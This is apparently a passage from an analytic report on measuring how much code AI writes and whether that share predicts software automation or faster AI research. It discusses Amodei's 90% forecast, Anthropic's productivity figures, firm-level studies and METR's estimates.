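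- who reviewed the change, and which tests and security scans it passed

For each flaw, an organization should record the commits that introduced and fixed it, how severe it was, and how and when someone found it. The dates matter because people have had less time to find flaws in recent code. If most AI code is six months old and most human code is five years old, counting known flaws will favour the AI code.

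The organization also needs to know how much code each model wrote. A model with 12 flaws in 40,000 lines has a lower rate (0.3 per thousand lines) than one with 9 flaws in 10,000 lines (0.9 per thousand). Human-written code needs its own label too, because a missing AI record may only mean that the logging failed. Line-level tools such as Git AI can supply much of this information, but they don't record the kind of task or how carefully someone reviewed the code.

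These records usually stay inside the organization, but a flaw in its code may affect thousands of others that use it. Khosravani and Mockus therefore call for a standard way to record AI involvement in Git commits, similar to the `Signed-off-by` line that contributors to many projects add to certify that they have the right to submit their code.

The information could also go in a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a product's components and their versions. Companies use these lists to check whether a newly discovered flaw in an outside library affects them. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can also list AI models that ship inside a product, but such a listing doesn't show whether a model wrote any of the product's code.

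SPDX and CycloneDX can both record where AI helped write code. SPDX can describe a range of lines within a file, CycloneDX can list the commits behind a component, and both accept additional notes. However, a typical bill of materials has one entry for a whole library. A note that AI helped write the library would soon apply to nearly every entry and would not help anyone find a flaw. Listing every AI-written line would make the file enormous, and the line numbers would change with each release.

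It would be more practical to keep the detailed records with the source code and use the bill of materials to point to them. Suppose a security team finds a flaw in a date-handling library. The bill of materials identifies the library's version and the commit from which its developers built it. The developers trace the faulty line to an earlier commit, and their records show which model wrote the line and what instructions it was given. They can then search for other code that the same model wrote for similar tasks, and warn customers whose products include that code.

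This works only if the library's developers kept the records and will share what they find. A customer can't trace a closed-source supplier's code without the supplier's help, and the supplier may not want to reveal that an AI tool caused a costly flaw. A contract could require suppliers to keep the records for as long as they support the product and to investigate when a customer reports a flaw.

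## From share of output to forecasts of automation

People also use the AI share to forecast when AI will take over software work and how much it will speed up AI research. Such forecasts require a figure that measures the same thing from year to year and a way to convert it into work done, but the best-known one had neither.

### Amodei's forecast

At the Council on Foreign Relations in Washington in March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered a question about jobs. He said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months", and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it was writing "essentially all of the code" (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, make the main design decisions and judge whether a design was secure.

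Amodei gave no unit or denominator and didn't say whose code he meant. Retellings made his forecast sound more certain. A photo caption in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) dropped the "may" and described him as predicting that AI would write all code within a year.

The six-month forecast period ended in September 2025. The Information concluded that the forecast had failed, based partly on an assessment by Claude, which graded it an F. Claude estimated from industry surveys that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A startup founder told the publication that 90% was plausible for the parts of an app that users see, but that the share was much lower for the systems behind them.

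In an interview with Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, Amodei maintained that the forecast had come true, calling it "absolutely true" at Anthropic and at some of the companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei limited the claim to "many teams".

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, checked the claim that October in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* Drawing on public statements and private conversations with Anthropic staff, he put AI's share of merged lines at about 50% across the company and around 90% on a minority of teams. AI's share of all useful code, including scripts run only once, was closer to 90% than to 50%. These are an outsider's estimates, because Anthropic had not yet published a measured figure.

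Anthropic put the AI-generated share of its merged lines of code at more than 80% for May 2026, fourteen months after the forecast. Its leaders estimated that the share was 90% or more when scripts and experimental code were included. For the industry as a whole, the best evidence is the developer surveys described earlier.

| Code counted | Autumn 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines merged at Anthropic | About 50% | More than 80% |
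| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts | Closer to 90% than 50% | 90% or more |
| Code by professional developers generally | 22% to 42% | 47% to 53% |

The forecast was roughly right for Anthropic by the broadest count, but wrong by a wide margin for the industry. For merged lines at Anthropic, the forecast date was too early by at least several months, and the company's published figure still doesn't show that the share has reached 90%. Greenblatt had expected that share to reach 90% between nine and fifteen months after the forecast, which may turn out to be about right.

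By early 2026 Amodei was playing down the measure. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said that the 90% had "happened, at least at some places", but called it "a very weak criterion". People had thought he was predicting that companies would need 90% fewer software engineers. He described later steps in which AI writes all the code, then does 90% of an engineer's whole job, then all of today's job. Demand for engineers falls by 90% only further on.

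### Why a share is not a speedup

Suppose a programmer spends 16 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and the rest on design, testing, review and meetings. AI takes over 90% of the coding, which used to take 14.4 hours, and saves 80% of that time. The same work now takes about 28.5 hours, so the programmer is about 1.4 times as fast. In general,

speedup = 1 / (1 − c × a × s),

where c is the fraction of the job that is coding, a is the fraction of the coding that AI takes over, and s is the fraction of time saved on that part. Here that is 1 / (1 − 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.8), or 1.4. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, the other 24 hours of work would remain and the speedup would be only 1.67.

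The calculation also assumes that the 90% of lines AI writes used to take 90% of the coding time. If those lines are mostly routine and used to take half of the coding time, the speedup is only about 1.2. AI can also slow developers down, as it did in METR's 2025 trial.

AI can also add code that nobody would otherwise have written. Suppose a person writes 100 lines and AI adds 900 lines that are each worth a tenth as much. The AI share is 90%, but the total value grows by a factor of 1.9, from 100 to 190. The share would still be 90% if the AI's lines were worth as much as the person's, and the value grew by a factor of 10, or if they were worthless, and the value didn't grow at all.

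Greenblatt guessed that a 90% share at Anthropic would make its engineers less than twice as productive, partly because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce. A reader objected that good companies hold developers responsible for the quality of what they merge, and expected at least a fourfold gain. But well-written code can still be worth little. For example, a web page for viewing the progress of an experiment may work perfectly and save its users only a few minutes a month.

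In the interview with Amodei, Patel pointed out that by one measure automation finished long ago, because compilers write all the lines of software. Compilers translate a programmer's code into instructions that a processor can run, but people don't conclude from this that programmers have nothing to do.

### From lines to research at Anthropic

Anthropic has published figures for both code and productivity, so outsiders can try to convert one into the other. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

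In March 2026 the company also polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases. METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

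The eightfold rise provides a rough check on the 80% share. If engineers still wrote as many lines by hand as in 2024, AI would have written 87.5% of the code. If AI's share is 80%, the remaining 20% is 1.6 times everything an engineer merged in 2024. Engineers probably don't write more by hand now, since one employee reported having written no code for about five months. The remaining 20% therefore probably includes much of the auto-generated and unattributed code described earlier.

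Kwa (2026), in a note that some colleagues at METR disagree with, estimates how much more research the extra code makes possible. The simplest version treats research output as

Y = Cᵝ × Oᴮ, with B = 1 − β,

where C is the amount of code, O is the amount of all other research work, and β is the fraction of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If β is one half and code grows eightfold while other work stays the same, output grows by the square root of 8, or 2.8 times.

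This is much more than the 1.4 in the example above, mainly because that example kept the mix of work fixed. A programmer who does the same mix of work 1.4 times as fast merges only 1.4 times as much code. Kwa shows that if code and other work had to grow in step, and coding took half of the time, even infinitely fast coding could only double the amount of code. Anthropic's code grew far more than that, so its staff must have changed their mix of work. Kwa assumes they wrote the additional code because it was worth their time. If they wrote it because it was easy or fun, the estimate is too high.

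AI code may also be wordier. In METR's 2025 trial, the ten developers who could be compared added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy, its true growth is 4.4-fold. Kwa's more detailed model then gives a gain of 1.8 to 2.1 times. But wordiness is unlikely to explain most of the recent growth, because lines per person were already 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI probably wrote most of the code, and have more than tripled since. Kwa's central estimate of the gain is about 2.5 times.

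Other estimates are lower. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that Greenblatt put the true gain in labour productivity at about 1.6 times, compared with the staff's estimate of 4 times. *My picture of the present in AI* (April 2026) gives the same figure as Greenblatt for research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 1.4 at the start of the year.

| What increased at Anthropic | Estimate | Date |
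|---|---|---|
| Lines merged per engineer | 8 times | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Research staff's output, by their own estimate | 4 times | March 2026 |
| Researchers' output, by Kwa's estimate | About 2.5 times | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Labour productivity, by Greenblatt's estimate | 1.6 times | Spring 2026 |
| Overall speed, by Amodei's estimate | 1.15 to 1.2 times | Early 2026 |

Some of these estimates differ because some measure the gain in labour and others measure the gain in overall research speed. AI research needs computing power as well as people, so faster researchers don't speed it up in proportion. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Greenblatt in which overall speed grows as labour to the power of 0.55, so multiplying labour by 2.83 multiplies research speed by only 1.77.

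### Other companies

Anthropic is an unusual company, and it sells the tool whose effect it is measuring. Evidence from ordinary firms shows much smaller gains. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from Jellyfish, which tracks the work of engineering teams. The data cover about 300 million events, including code changes, tasks, meetings and reviews, at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026.

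The firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton compared the change in each firm's output after adoption with the change over the same period at firms that hadn't yet adopted. This method, called staggered difference-in-differences, gives the effect of AI only if output in the two groups would have changed similarly without it. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because the time a firm takes over legal approval, security checks and trials has little to do with how fast it is growing.

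| Measure of code | After adopting AI assistants | After adopting AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |

All three effects were statistically significant for agents, but only the effect on commits was significant for assistants. These are averages for whole firms, including engineers who rarely use the tools, so the effect on a regular user is probably larger.

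Finished work increased much less. Chen and Stratton counted completed projects and the tasks that engineers resolved in Jira, a project-tracking program. Engineers normally resolve a task once its code is in use. Both counts rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but the increases were not statistically significant, and the results rule out a rise of more than 12%. Tasks could have become larger, which would hide growth in output, but there was no sign of this in a model's predictions of how long each task would take an engineer.

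Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, more changes needed revision, and reviewers left more comments. Much of the extra effort went into checking code, so a forecaster who knew only that AI was writing more of it would have overestimated the increase in finished software. The result is a good guide to the first effects of adoption but a poor guide to the long run, because reviewers may catch up as firms reorganize or let AI do more of the checking, and agents have improved since the data ended in March 2026.

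Older evidence, from before coding agents were common, also shows a large AI share alongside a small gain in output. In a preprint, Daniotti and colleagues estimated that moving from no AI use to 30% raised a developer's quarterly commits by 2.4%. They compared each developer with the same person in other quarters, but note that this design isn't ideal for showing cause and effect.

In the same preprint, the estimated value of a 30% share varies almost sevenfold with the conversion used. Daniotti and colleagues put US wages for programming at $400 billion to $600 billion a year, so a 2.4% gain would be worth $9.6 billion to $14.4 billion. When they instead used the time savings from three randomized trials, the same share was worth $64 billion to $96 billion.

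### How errors distort a trend

A forecaster may care more about the direction of the AI share than its level. A constant error has little effect on a trend, but measurement methods keep changing. Suppose the true share at a company rises from 50% to 60% in a year, while better logging raises the fraction of AI code that the company detects from 60% to 90%. With no false positives, the measured share rises from 30% to 54%. Extending that trend would put the AI share at 90% in another year and a half, but at the true rate of ten points a year, reaching 90% would take three years.

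Imperfect recall can also make growth in AI's share appear to stop. If a system detects only 85% of AI code, the measured share can never exceed 85%, however much AI writes. An analyst could mistake that ceiling for a limit on what AI can do. An audit of a random sample each year would show whether the plateau came from detection or from AI itself, and whether recall had changed.

The AI share stops being informative near 100%, even if measured perfectly. If people keep writing the same amount of code and AI adds the rest, the share is 1 − 1/M, where M is total code divided by the amount before AI. The table applies this formula to the growth in lines per person that Kwa gives for Anthropic, except in the last row, which is invented.

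| Period | Lines per person, relative to before AI | Implied AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.5 | 60% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8 | 83% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8 | 87.5% |
| If output doubled again | 16 | 94% |

The last doubling adds only six percentage points, which is about the size of the gaps in a good attribution system. The tools can improve a great deal while the share barely changes. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on its engineers' most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged whether each attempt succeeded, so the exact rate is uncertain, but a share already above 80% had little room to reflect such a large improvement.

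One partial remedy is to track the share of output that people still produce. A rise in the AI share from 90% to 95% halves the human share, and so does a rise from 98% to 99%. This keeps progress visible as the AI share nears 100%, but small measurement errors matter more. If a company's system wrongly credits people with 3% of all lines, a true human share of 1% will look like 4%.

### Other indicators

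Forecasters have several other measures that don't depend on who wrote each line. The most widely used is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Anthropic cites horizons of about four minutes for its best model in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. It puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months, down from seven. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

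The time horizon has no upper limit, so it doesn't flatten out as a share does. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to how people use it, but reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. The tasks are mostly software tasks with clear answers, but readers often treat the graph as a forecast for office work in general. Kinniment and colleagues had models design new tests of AI systems, a task that takes judgement, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

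METR (2026) adds that the time horizon counts each task only as a pass or a fail and sets no fixed budget for the model. It proposes an "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people become better value than an AI agent at improving something. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where each 1% improvement cost roughly $2,500 in human labour. Two older models made no real progress, and the best agents were better value than people only up to about $3,000. That was a modest result as of July 2026, but it does not measure what people and agents can do together.

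Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. Since the first models trained to reason at length came out in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training. Such an index measures what models can do on tests, so it can rise while companies are still working out how to use the models.

Another measure estimates the effort behind merged code instead of counting its lines. Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each merged pull request in the repository for OpenAI's Codex. On a small but growing fraction of working days, a single contributor merged more than 24 hours' worth of estimated work. This measure corrects for wordy code if the models' estimates are sound, but not for laborious work that wasn't worth doing.

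### Measuring the speed of research

The most direct way to tell whether AI is speeding up AI research is to measure how fast models are improving. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026, interviewing staff and examining internal data. It estimates in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

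Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

Even a reliable measure of a speedup wouldn't show what caused it. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, pointed out in November 2026 that OpenAI's models had a similar doubling in pace in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to explain it. The likely cause was reinforcement learning applied to reasoning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Anthropic may have got the same benefit a year later. METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI played a larger role in late 2025,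 but it attributes most of the current acceleration to AI.

Pretraining loss raises the same problem. It measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI published results for 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

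*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a more ordinary explanation for what looks like a dramatic acceleration. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so when it solved the problem, two years of human research and unused computing power could have produced their gains all at once. Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. A forecaster who relied on loss alone would miss improvements from reinforcement learning.

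These measures have nonetheless changed forecasts more than any share of code has. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) moved strongly towards expecting AI research to be fully automated soon, but only moderately towards expecting runaway progress afterward. Davidson divides the feedback loop into three steps: better models add research labour, more labour raises research effort, and more effort produces better models. The AI share of code is evidence about the first step at most. It doesn't show whether a shortage of computing power will hold back the second step, or whether new ideas are getting harder to find in the third.

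### An early signal or a misleading one

The argument for tracking the AI share is that it is easy to collect and changes early. Greenblatt criticizes Amodei's claim but thinks the AI share of merged lines has "some predictive signal" and may be worth tracking because it is easier to measure than a speedup. At Anthropic, this share rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to about half by October, when METR estimates that the company's models began improving faster. METR notes that measures of model capability, by contrast, always lag because they capture progress only once it appears in a finished model.

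The argument against forecasting automation from AI's share of output is that the share can rise for reasons that have little to do with progress. Staff may use AI as much as possible to learn how to use it, or to test their own company's product. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, code output rose by up to 30% without a clear increase in finished work. One company's experience also can't show that a high share leads to faster research, especially if nostalgebraist is right about what caused the acceleration.

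Both views fit the evidence if the share is treated as a measure of adoption. The share is most informative while it climbs from about 10% to 80% within one organization that measures it the same way throughout. A rise in that range shows that people trust AI with routine work, which has to happen before AI can do whole projects. Above that range, the amount of code per engineer, the length of tasks that AI completes alone and the time people spend on review all have more room to change than the share does.

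A forecast about the share also has to be specific enough to be proven wrong. Amodei's forecast could have read: "By 10 September 2025, Claude will have written at least 90% of the lines merged at Anthropic that month, leaving out files that conventional software generates." Auditors could then have tested it on a few hundred randomly chosen lines. Greenblatt would prefer forecasts about more meaningful outcomes, such as which engineering tasks AI will do alone or how much it will speed up engineers. He would want equally clear rules for deciding whether those forecasts came true.
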